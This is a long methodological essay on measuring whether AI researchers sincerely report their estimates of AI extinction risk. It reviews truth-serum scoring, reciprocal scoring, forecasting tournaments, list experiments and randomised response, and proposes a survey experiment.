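Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Prelec tried the truth serum on academic psychologists in a survey published in 2012. They emailed 5,964 psychologists at major American universities, and 2,155 responded. The anonymous survey asked whether they had ever engaged in each of ten questionable research practices. Respondents also estimated what percentage of other psychologists had engaged in each practice, and what percentage of those would admit it.

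Because the survey was anonymous, the team could not pay people according to their scores, so it promised to donate to a charity each respondent chose. One group read that the size of the donation would depend on how truthful they were, as judged by an algorithm published in the journal *Science*. The control group read only that the team would make a donation. The table shows the percentage who admitted to each practice, for four of the practices.

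| Practice | Control group | Truth serum group |
|---|---|---|
| Not reporting all of a study's outcome measures | 63.4% | 66.5% |
| Presenting an unexpected finding as predicted | 27.0% | 35.0% |
| Stopping data collection early after getting the desired result | 15.6% | 22.5% |
| Falsifying data | 0.6% | 1.7% |

Only the increases for unexpected findings and early stopping passed the team's significance threshold for ten comparisons. The near-tripling for falsified data is based on very few people. Across the other nine practices, the average admission rate was 36.6% with the serum and 33.0% without. But the serum tended to have more effect on practices that psychologists found harder to defend, as expected if people had been hiding them.

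This is the best evidence that a payment rule that needs no outcome can change what scientists say on a sensitive subject. It is weaker evidence for Prelec's formula, which respondents saw only if they followed a link to the article. They may have become more candid because they thought the algorithm could detect lies, or because they didn't want a lie to cost a charity money. Any lies were also probably denials, since hardly anyone would falsely confess to misconduct. AI researchers could be overstating or understating the danger, so a change in their answers would be harder to interpret.

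Klaus Fiedler and Norbert Schwarz criticized the survey's questions and conclusions in *Questionable Research Practices Revisited* (2015). They point out that an honest researcher could hardly deny some of the practices, such as leaving out measures, because no journal has room for every measure in a study. They also object to measuring how common a practice is by the share of people who have ever done it, since nearly everyone has told a lie but most statements are not lies. When they surveyed 1,138 German psychologists with clearer questions, 47% admitted they had at least once presented an unexpected finding as predicted, but the practice affected only an estimated 10% of findings.

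These objections do not explain the difference between the two American groups, which answered the same flawed questions. Another of Fiedler and Schwarz's results is a bigger problem for the truth serum. They asked 35 graduate students in the Netherlands how often all behavioural scientists use each practice across all their hypothesis tests. These estimates should have been far lower than the share of American psychologists who had ever used the practice, but they were nearly the same. The students seem to have judged how familiar or plausible each practice sounded. If AI researchers predict their colleagues' answers in the same way, the information scores will partly reflect those impressions.

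### Two disappointing trials

Later tests have been mixed. Frank and colleagues (2017) found that the serum improved honesty in reports of coin flips and dice rolls, where the experimenters knew what distribution honest reports should produce. Researchers don't know this distribution for questions about opinions. Schoenegger and Verheyen (2022), in *Taking a Closer Look at the Bayesian Truth Serum*, tried to replicate an earlier positive result and found no significant difference between people scored by the serum and people without that incentive. They also found weak evidence that merely predicting other people's answers changes one's own. A team testing the serum on AI researchers would therefore need to ask the control group for predictions as well.

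In *Does Truth Pay?*, Neville and Williams (2025) tested truth serum payments with 877 people in six English-speaking countries. Participants rated ten statements that many people would be embarrassed to endorse, such as "Some groups of people are simply inferior to other groups." One group received a flat fee. In the other two groups, participants with truth serum scores in the top half could earn up to £1 extra. One of these groups received part of its bonus midway to build trust in the scheme. They predicted that more people would admit to unpopular views under the serum.

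It had the opposite effect. On a scale from 10 to 50, average agreement was 25.0 in the flat-fee group and about 23 in both serum groups. Neville and Williams suggest that people may have tried to please researchers who had said they would assess truthfulness. They also concede that they may have misjudged which answers were embarrassing. For example, a young and educated sample may say without thinking that younger people are more productive at work, in which case disagreeing could be the more considered answer.

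The serum changed the answers, but it is unclear whether it made them more honest. An extinction survey would face the same problem. If the median fell from 5% to 2% under the serum, the survey team could not tell whether researchers had stopped exaggerating or had started giving the number they thought an algorithm would rate as credible.

### Matching and markets

Two later methods use the same insight with simpler payments. In choice matching, which Jakša Cvitanić and colleagues proposed in 2019, a respondent's score depends partly on how well the people who chose the same answer predicted everyone's answers. In the example above, a researcher whose own estimate is 10% or more expects half the field to say "yes". If she says "no", she ties her score to people who predict 33%, which she thinks is too low. She expects to score better by answering truthfully, because that ties her score to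 people who share her prediction.

Aurélien Baillon's Bayesian markets, from 2017, turn the prediction into a trade. Respondents answer a yes-or-no question, and those who say "yes" may buy an asset that pays one cent for every percentage point of respondents who said "yes". Those who say "no" may sell it. At a price of 40 cents, the researcher whose estimate is 10% or more expects the asset to pay 50 cents and wants to buy, while the one whose estimate is below 10% expects 33 cents and wants to sell. Each has to answer truthfully to make the trade she wants. Both methods are easier to explain than a sum of logarithms, but they still work only if respondents' private views affect how they expect others to answer, and if those others answer honestly.

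### Predicting the other team

Under reciprocal scoring, people forecast each other's answers instead of giving their opinions. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) divide forecasters with good records into separate groups and pay each person according to how closely she predicts the other group's median. If she expects the other group to work hard and have no particular bias, her best guess at its median is her own best estimate of the truth.

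Their model assumes that a forecaster cares about being right for its own sake, with strength α, and about the prize for matching the others, with strength π. If she loses satisfaction in proportion to the square of each error, her best forecast is

f = (α × T + π × M) / (α + π)

where T is her estimate of the truth and M is her estimate of the others' typical forecast. In the model everyone has an unbiased clue to the truth, so T and M are equal and she reports her honest estimate however large the prize.

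Rewarding forecasters for matching each other's answers can encourage laziness. Suppose three forecasters estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and win a prize only if their numbers match. They could all write zero and win without doing any work. Karger and colleagues argue that this shortcut fails once everyone knows that at least one forecaster is conscientious, because the others can then match her only by working through the problem themselves.

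A June 2021 experiment tested reciprocal scoring on questions with answers that would be known within weeks, such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. After exclusions, 1,284 people took part. One group competed for $100 prizes for accuracy. The reciprocal scoring group competed for prizes of the same size for coming closest to a panel of superforecasters. A control group could win $100 only by lottery. Scores were measured relative to the control group's average error, and lower scores were better. The median was −0.53 for people paid for accuracy, −0.52 for those paid to match the panel and −0.34 for the control group. When forecasters had to describe a whole range of possible outcomes, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than paying for accuracy but better than the lottery.

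The experiment shows that reciprocal scoring can make people try harder. It provides little evidence about insincerity, because few people would use a forecast of oil prices to express a loyalty. The superforecasters on the panel were also competing for prizes based on what happened, which gave them an incentive to be accurate that a panel forecasting extinction can't have.

Karger and colleagues also used the method in August 2020 to estimate how many American lives 13 pandemic policies would save. Two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters worked separately for two weeks, and their rankings of the policies agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.83. This agreement did not ensure accuracy, since the forecasters' median for American COVID-19 deaths in 2021 was about 110,000 and the country had recorded nearly three times as many by the end of September. In an anonymous questionnaire afterwards,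 7 of 19 participants said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact beliefs, though on average they thought the difference was only about 15%.

### The 2022 tournament

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend reciprocal scoring for long-range questions about threats to humanity in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*. The method's largest trial on such questions was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022 with 169 superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. Participants first forecast alone, then discussed their forecasts in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, and later joined mixed teams in which they tried to persuade one another.

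For questions about the distant future, participants gave their own probabilities and also predicted the medians of the experts and the superforecasters. Reciprocal scoring rewarded accurate predictions of those medians, so participants had a reason to study the arguments but no direct reward for stating their own probabilities honestly.

In Karger's 2023 report on the tournament, the final median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. Extinction meant fewer than 5,000 people left alive. Individual answers differed far more than these medians did. Excluding seven people who answered exactly zero, the middle 90% of participants gave answers ranging from about one in a million to 37%.

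Months of argument hardly moved the groups closer to agreement, although participants exchanged millions of words and the organisers rewarded persuasive arguments. Participants may have felt free to look for evidence on their own side because they would not face an embarrassing result. The organisers found that the participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the distant future, but not for the next few years. This pattern could reflect expressive responding, since exaggeration is safest where nobody can check, or a sincere belief that AI will become dangerous only once it is much more capable.

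The most worried participants also overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk, which is some evidence that they were sincere. They stood to lose money if they predicted those forecasts wrongly, so someone who privately thought the risk was small and gave a high number only for show should have predicted lower numbers for everyone else. People who really hold an opinion tend to overestimate how many others share it, and Prelec's rule relies on this tendency. The evidence is not conclusive, because people who exaggerate might expect others to exaggerate too.

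### Eleven sceptics and eleven worriers

The institute followed up in 2023 with a smaller project, which Josh Rosenberg and colleagues described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). It brought together 11 experts who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. The two groups spent weeks reading and discussing each other's arguments, but neither moved far towards the other. At the end, the worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%.

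The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best candidates was whether an independent evaluator would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down, but the participants expected the answer to narrow the gap of about 20 points by only one point on average.

The groups were much closer on a longer timescale. The sceptics gave a median probability of 30%, and the worried group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to have been about how soon AI will transform the world and how hard it would be to wipe out humanity. A sceptic who wanted to show support for AI had no reason to answer 30%, so the sceptics, at least, seem to have been doing more than defending a side.

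### Checking the forecasts that have come due

By mid-2025, events had settled some of the tournament's short-term questions, 38 out of 172 according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. They covered subjects including AI benchmarks, renewable energy and nuclear weapons. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. The results therefore give no general reason to prefer the superforecasters' 0.38% to the experts' 3%, or the reverse.

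Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more than the experts. On average, the superforecasters had given a 9.7% chance to the levels of progress that AI went on to reach, while the experts had given 24.6%. For example, the superforecasters' median chance of AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 was 2.3%, and the experts' was 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

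This counts against the superforecasters' view of how fast AI improves, but less directly against their view of extinction. A person can underestimate progress and still be right that humanity would survive a hostile AI. The errors also weaken Karger and colleagues' defence of reciprocal scoring, which is that people have no reason to allow for bias in a panel with a strong record. These superforecasters had strong records, mostly on geopolitics and economics, but still tended to err in the same direction about AI.

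### When the consensus is the exaggeration

Critics object that all these rules pay people for anticipating one another, so a group that exaggerates together could keep doing so and still be paid. The objection is partly right about the truth serum. In the earlier survey, 40% say their probability of AI catastrophe is at least 10%. If only 25% believe it and the other 15% say so out of loyalty to worried colleagues, the information scores depend on whether respondents expected those insincere answers.

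| Predicted share of "yes" | Score for "yes" | Score for "no" |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.47 | −0.22 |
| 40% | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | −0.22 | 0.18 |

If respondents predict what their colleagues believe and overlook that some will exaggerate out of loyalty, the rule pays people for exaggerating and penalises those who honestly say "no". If they predict the exaggeration exactly, the rule neither rewards nor penalises honesty. It favours an honest "no" only if they expect more exaggeration than there is.

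Exaggeration does less damage when only some people do it. In the earlier example of a field that is either worried or calm, an honest researcher whose estimate is below 10% expects to score 0.33 more for "no" than for "yes". Suppose a quarter of the people like her always say "yes" out of loyalty, and everyone knows it. Her advantage falls to 0.16, because the answers now carry less information about the field. If nine in ten of them do it, her advantage is about 0.05. At $10 a point, it has dropped from $3.27 to around 50 cents, and many people would give up 50 cents to stay on good terms with their own side. The truth serum could therefore discourage exaggeration where it is uncommon, but would be nearly useless where it is the norm.

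Reciprocal scoring, which rewards predicting another group's median, is more open to distortion. A researcher might privately put the risk at 1% but expect the other group's median to be 5%. If she cares equally about reporting her belief and winning the prize, the formula makes 3% her best answer. If she cares three times as much about the prize, her best answer is 4%. A bigger prize therefore moves her answer further from her belief, whereas a bigger accuracy payment on a question with a known outcome would move it closer.

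The survey team could avoid rewarding AI researchers for following their field's habits by paying them to predict the median of an outside panel, such as superforecasters. But an expert who sincerely believed the risk was 3% and knew the tournament results would then earn the most by answering close to 0.38%. The experts' median would fall sharply even if none of them had been exaggerating.

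## Indirect questions and an experiment that could separate belief from expression

Survey teams can try to make honest answers safer to give instead of rewarding them. With an indirect question, nobody can tell what a particular person answered, but the team can still estimate what share of the group would say yes.

### Hiding an answer in a count

To run a list experiment on extinction, a team would split 2,000 AI researchers at random into two groups. The first group would see four statements and report how many of them are true, but not which ones:

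- I have reviewed papers for a conference this year.
- I expect to leave research within ten years.
- I have lived in more than two countries.
- I prefer theory to experiments.

The second group would see the same four statements plus a fifth: "I think there is at least a 10% chance that AI causes human extinction."

Suppose the first group's average count is 1.80 and the second's is 2.18. Because the groups were assigned at random, they should agree with the other four statements equally often. The extra 0.38 must come from the fifth, which means about 38% of researchers agree with it. A researcher who reports "3" does not reveal what she thinks about extinction. Her count reveals her view only if she agrees with all five statements or none, so teams choose the other four so that few people would agree with all or none of them.

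Protecting respondents' privacy this way makes the estimate much less precise. If the counts have a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of the difference is √(1/1,000 + 1/1,000), or 0.045. The margin of error is then about 9 percentage points, so the true share could easily be anywhere from 29% to 47%. Asking fewer than 120 people directly would give an equally precise estimate.

To find out whether researchers exaggerate, the team would also have to ask a third group directly and compare the results. With 1,000 people in that group too, the comparison would have a good chance of detecting exaggeration only if the direct answers were too high by about 13 percentage points or more. Careless respondents would add another error. People who pick a count at random will average 2 on the short list and 2.5 on the long one, so the method would count half of them as believers.

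Adam Berinsky's list experiment on whether Barack Obama is a Muslim, summarised in the supplement to *Expressive Survey Responding*, had a similar problem. Among Republicans, the average count rose from 2.02 to 2.40 when the list included the rumour, which suggests that about 37% believed it. When asked directly, 44% said they did. That gap could reflect a little expressive responding, but the gap among Democrats was larger, with 4% on the list measure and 13% when asked directly, and they had no obvious reason to spread a rumour about their own president. The Republican gap may therefore owe as much to chance or the method as to party loyalty.

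### Letting a die answer for some people

The statistician Stanley Warner introduced randomised response in 1965. In a common version, each respondent rolls a die where nobody else can see it. She says "yes" if it lands on 1, "no" if it lands on 6, and answers truthfully otherwise. Nobody can tell whether a "yes" came from her or from the die, but the team knows how often dice land on 1. If π is the share of people whose true answer is "yes", the share who say it should be

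1/6 + (2/3) × π

If 420 of 1,000 researchers say "yes" to the statement about extinction, the estimate of π is 38%, with a margin of error of 4.6 points. That margin is about half the list experiment's, even though this design uses half as many people.

This works only if people answer as the die roll requires. A researcher who finds talk of extinction ridiculous may refuse to say "yes" even when he rolls a 1. If one in ten of the people who roll a 1 say "no" instead, the estimate falls by 2.5 percentage points.

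### Checks against the truth

Bryn Rosenfeld, Kosuke Imai and Jacob Shapiro tested both methods in Mississippi, where voters had rejected an anti-abortion amendment in 2011. In *An Empirical Validation Study of Popular Survey Methodologies for Sensitive Questions* (2016), they compared survey answers with the official count. When they asked people directly, far too few admitted to voting against the amendment. Both indirect methods came much closer to the official count, and randomised response came closer than the list.

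Other checks have been less encouraging. Gerty Lensvelt-Mulders and colleagues (2005) reviewed six studies in which researchers knew the true answer for each person. On average, 38% of answers were wrong with randomised response and 49% with other methods, so the technique helped but most of the error remained. In *More Is Not Always Better* (2018), Marc Höglinger and Ben Jann had 6,505 people play online dice games in which they could cheat for money, then asked them whether they had cheated. They found that no version of randomised response was more accurate overall than asking directly. One version produced more true confessions, but also a sizeable number of false ones.

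The people in these studies had a reason to fear exposure, but a researcher who enjoys warning that AI may kill everyone has the opposite motive. Neither method stops her from exaggerating, because she can say "yes" whatever the die shows or add one to her count in a list experiment. Reporting "3" may be less satisfying than typing "50%", so a list could discourage some expressive answers, but list experiments on American partisans have not found clear evidence of this.

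Indirect questions would be more useful for finding researchers who hide their worry, because these researchers could safely count the statement about extinction as true. If a list experiment showed much higher agreement with that statement than a direct question, that would suggest the published figures are too low. But ESPAI already promises to anonymise its results, so the extra privacy may not change many answers.

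### Giving the opinion somewhere else to go

A diner who hated the food but liked the waiter may rate the service as terrible if the restaurant asks only about service. If it asks about the food first, she can complain there and rate the waiter fairly. Yair and Huber (2021), in *How Robust Is Evidence of Partisan Perceptual Bias in Survey Responses?*, applied this idea to politics. They designed their method partly for questions whose answers nobody can check, which makes it a natural candidate for survey questions about human extinction.

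They tested it on physical attraction. In three experiments in 2017, a total of 2,274 people each saw a photograph of someone of the opposite sex and a short profile. Some profiles mentioned the person's party or presidential vote. Democrats rated Republicans and Trump supporters almost a point lower on a seven-point scale than people whose profiles didn't mention politics.

Some respondents could "blow off steam" by saying what they thought of the person's politics before giving a rating. Others learned that they could do so afterwards. Together, the two treatments cut the Democrats' bias by 48%. Republicans had shown no such bias, and the treatments did not significantly change their ratings.

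*Expressive Survey Responding* gives two reasons for caution. Partisans don't feel deeply about beauty, so the result may not carry over to subjects they do feel deeply about. The question also asked about "attractiveness" without specifying physical attractiveness. A Democrat might sincerely find a Trump supporter's politics unattractive, but leave politics out of the rating after addressing it separately. The treatment would then have changed how she understood the question, and both ratings would be honest.

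Later results are weaker. Yair and Schaffner (2022), in *Response Decoupling and Partisans' Evaluations of Politicians' Transgressions*, let people say whether a politician's misconduct had anything to do with his performance before they judged the misconduct. In Israel, this made right-wing voters somewhat more willing to say that Benjamin Netanyahu had acted inappropriately by hosting his son during a lockdown. Two American experiments, on remarks by Donald Trump and Joe Biden and on allegations against a congressman, found no significant effect. Across a dozen American experiments that gave people another way to express their partisan views, partisan gaps shrank by about 2% of the scale on average, a third of the effect of paying for correct answers.

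The method can still work on some questions. People often call a political statement a fact because they agree with it, but they do this less if they can first say whether they agree. Graham and Yair interpret their findings in *Less Partisan but No More Competent* as further evidence that people sometimes answer insincerely to make their own side look good, but note that other studies have found no sign of this.

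### A proposed experiment on AI researchers

The following design is this reference's own proposal, and nobody has run it. It would fit inside an ordinary ESPAI round with about 2,700 respondents. Everyone would answer the general version of the question about AI catastrophe, and the team would vary three things at random and independently of one another:

- **Accuracy:** A third of respondents get no incentive, a third read a plain appeal to answer as accurately as they can, and a third can earn a bonus under Bayesian truth serum, which rewards answers that are more common than respondents predicted.
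- **Anonymity:** Half get ESPAI's usual promise. The other half answer on a separate form that never records who they are, and claim their money on another site with a code that the team cannot link to their answers.
- **Attitude:** Half say how worried they are about AI, and whether society takes the danger too seriously or not seriously enough, just before they give a probability. The other half answer the same questions just afterwards.

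The team should assign people to these groups only after they have started the survey. If it advertised the bonus in the invitation, the groups might differ because different people replied. Everyone, not just the truth serum group, would also predict the other respondents' answers.

The bonus should depend on each person's own answer, because a shared prize would leave respondents freer to answer expressively. Andrea Robbett and Peter Matthews paid Americans for correct answers to political questions, but paid some of them only if most of their group was right. *Expressive Survey Responding* reports a partisan gap of about 5% of the scale among people whose own answer decided their pay and 13% among those who voted in groups.

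Instead of offering money, researchers can make the survey longer for people who give a particular answer. This method also needs no correct answer, but Berinsky's experiment shows why its results are hard to interpret. He told some Republicans that endorsing the rumour about Obama would bring five more minutes of questions, and endorsements fell from 44.4% to 41.6%. He told others that rejecting it would bring the extra questions, and endorsements rose to 47.7%. Roughly as many people changed their answer in one direction as in the other, apparently just to finish sooner.

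About six weeks later, the team would ask a random third of the respondents the same question again under the same conditions. People who used the anonymous form could make up a code word to link their two answers.

### What each kind of answer would produce

Sincere answers should be about the same in every group and in both rounds.

Expressive answers should change when the attitude questions come first, because respondents have already made their feelings clear. The appeal and the bonus should have the same effect. Worried researchers would lower their answers and sceptics would raise theirs, so the team should compare the spread of answers as well as the mean.

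Strategic answers are harder to detect. A researcher who reports a high number to influence policy has no reason to lower it after describing his worries, and would probably ignore the appeal too. The anonymous form should reveal people who hide a high number from colleagues, but the experiment could not distinguish a determined lobbyist from a sincere respondent.

The second round would be the main way to detect improvised answers. If the correlation between first and second answers were 0.6, about 40% of the variation in the first round would have come from something that did not last. About 450 people, half of those asked again, might reply, which would give the correlation a margin of error of about 0.06. Some would remember their earlier number, so the true correlation would be lower than the measured one.

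A team cannot assume that answers will be stable. Graham and Yair (2023) found that people who confidently believed the 2020 election was stolen still believed it later, but most political misperceptions that surveys measure are less stable.

Asking about worry first may bring disasters to mind, or lead someone who has just said she is very worried to choose a high number for consistency. Yair and Schaffner avoided a similar opening question because of the consistency problem. The team could check for these effects by adding a small group that isn't asked about its attitudes first. They would tell this group that such questions will follow, as Yair and Huber did.

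### What the experiment could detect

With n people in each of two groups, a team has an 80% chance of detecting a difference in means of

2.8 × standard deviation × √(2/n)

Grace and colleagues found a standard deviation of 23 points on the general question in 2023. With 1,350 people in each half of the sample, the team could reliably detect differences as small as about 2.5 points, or roughly 15% of the published mean. The table also gives the smallest detectable change in the share of respondents who answer 5% or more, assuming that share starts near 57.8%, the figure from ESPAI's long-run question.

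| Comparison | People per group | Change in mean | Change in share at 5% or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude questions before or after | 1,350 | 2.5 points | 5.3 points |
| Truth serum or no incentive | 900 | 3.0 points | 6.5 points |
| Whether stronger anonymity changes the effect of the attitude questions | 675 in each of four | 5.0 points | 10.6 points |

Comparing means would miss some important kinds of dishonesty. If one respondent in ten privately thinks 1% but writes 5%, perfect honesty would lower the mean by only 0.4 points, far too little to detect. But it would lower the share of answers at 5% or above by 10 points, which either of the first two comparisons would probably detect. The median drops below 5% once that share has fallen by 7.8 points, so the experiment is large enough to test the headline figure, provided the treatments do make people honest.

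With this many comparisons, some will look significant by chance. The team should name its main comparison in advance, and the best choice is the share of respondents who answer 5% or above. Grace's team preregistered its analysis in 2023, so this would not be a new burden.

### Paying the people who declined

None of this would reveal what nonresponders think. AI Impacts suggests paying some people much more than $50 to take the survey and estimating what difference it makes. In 1946, the statisticians Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz proposed a similar remedy: send a questionnaire to everyone, then try hard to get answers from a random sample of those who did not return it.

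After a round like the one in 2023, the team could pick 400 of the 15,681 nonresponders at random and offer each of them $500 for a short version of the survey, with telephone calls to those who ignored the email. If 60% accepted, it would have 240 answers. Suppose 45% of them gave the extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. The estimate for everyone invited would then be

0.15 × 57.8% + 0.85 × 45% = 46.9%

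and the median would be below 5%.

Such a small sample can be useful because it represents the nonresponders, who made up 85% of the people invited. In 2023, the true median would have been below 5% if fewer than 48.6% of nonresponders would have answered 5% or more. With 240 answers, the team would have nearly an 80% chance of distinguishing 48.6% from the 57.8% of respondents who answered 5% or more. The 160 people who still refused would remain a problem, but they would represent 34% of the field instead of 85%.

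The short version should keep the questions just before the one on extinction, so that the answers are comparable. The team could also offer $200 to some of the 400. If people who respond only when offered more money give the same answers as those who accept less, the people who still don't respond are less likely to have very different answers.

### Cost and ethics

Paying 2,700 respondents $50 each would cost $135,000, which any survey of this size would have to spend. Bonuses averaging $20 for the truth serum group would add $18,000, and paying $25 for each of 450 second answers would add about $11,000. Following up with nonresponders would cost another $120,000. A team with little money could run the experiment for about $30,000 more than an ordinary survey and leave the follow-up for later, but it would then learn nothing new about the 85% who didn't respond.

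Offering $500 is unlikely to pressure a well-paid engineer into responding, but it may seem unfair to people who replied promptly for $50. If word spread, some people would wait for a better offer next time. Some employers and countries also restrict such payments, and in 2023 the team could offer some people only a donation to charity.

The experiment must not deceive participants. If the anonymous form recorded internet addresses, the promise of anonymity would be false, and the participants with the most to hide would be the most likely to notice. Honesty is the best strategy under the truth serum only if other people are honest, so the instructions could accurately describe the bonus as "designed to reward honest answers" but could not say that "lying will cost you money". The University of Bonn's ethics committee approved the 2023 survey, and a new team would need approval for the bonuses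 and the second round.

### If nothing changes

If the mean is the same whether the attitude questions come before or after, the order of the questions can't have changed it by much more than a tenth, because the margin of error with 1,350 people in each half is 1.7 points. That would be strong evidence that the treatment had little effect, but weaker evidence that the answers were sincere. When Yair and Schaffner found little effect, they could not tell whether partisans had been sincere or whether one extra question was too weak to stop them from cheering for their party. Two of their experiments also had less than a one-in-four chance of detecting the reductions of 20% to 25% that they observed. A larger sample would make such reductions easier to detect, but it would not show whether a small effect meant sincere answers or a weak treatment.

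The team could learn more from a null result if it also asked a question that has a known answer but probably divides worried and sceptical researchers. It could ask what share of respondents in 2023 wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority. The answer was 70%, and worried researchers might guess higher than sceptics. If a bonus for accuracy narrowed the gap between the two groups' guesses, but the truth serum did not change the extinction answers, it would be harder to argue that researchers don't respond to incentives.

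Hunt Allcott's team found this kind of contrast in its COVID-19 survey. The payments did not narrow the partisan gap in forecasts of cases, but they cut the gap in forecasts of Trump's approval rating by almost half, from 1.14 standard deviations to 0.59. The null result on cases is more convincing because the same people responded to money on the approval question.

A fall in the extinction answers would also need checking, because people offered the bonus might give whatever number they thought the researchers wanted, and people who had just described their attitudes might read the question differently. The plain appeal has neither problem, but its results have been mixed. Prior's team found that one reduced partisan bias in 2008, while Bullock's team tried one the same year and found no effect. If the answers fell by a similar amount under all three treatments, exaggeration would be the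 simplest explanation, since each of the others applies to only one treatment.

Even then, the lower numbers might not predict researchers' behaviour better. *Expressive Survey Responding* points out that in Bullock's experiments, unpaid answers about political facts matched people's votes more closely than paid answers did. A researcher who answers 10% out of loyalty but 2% when offered a bonus may still sign petitions, choose projects and advise governments like someone who believes 10%.
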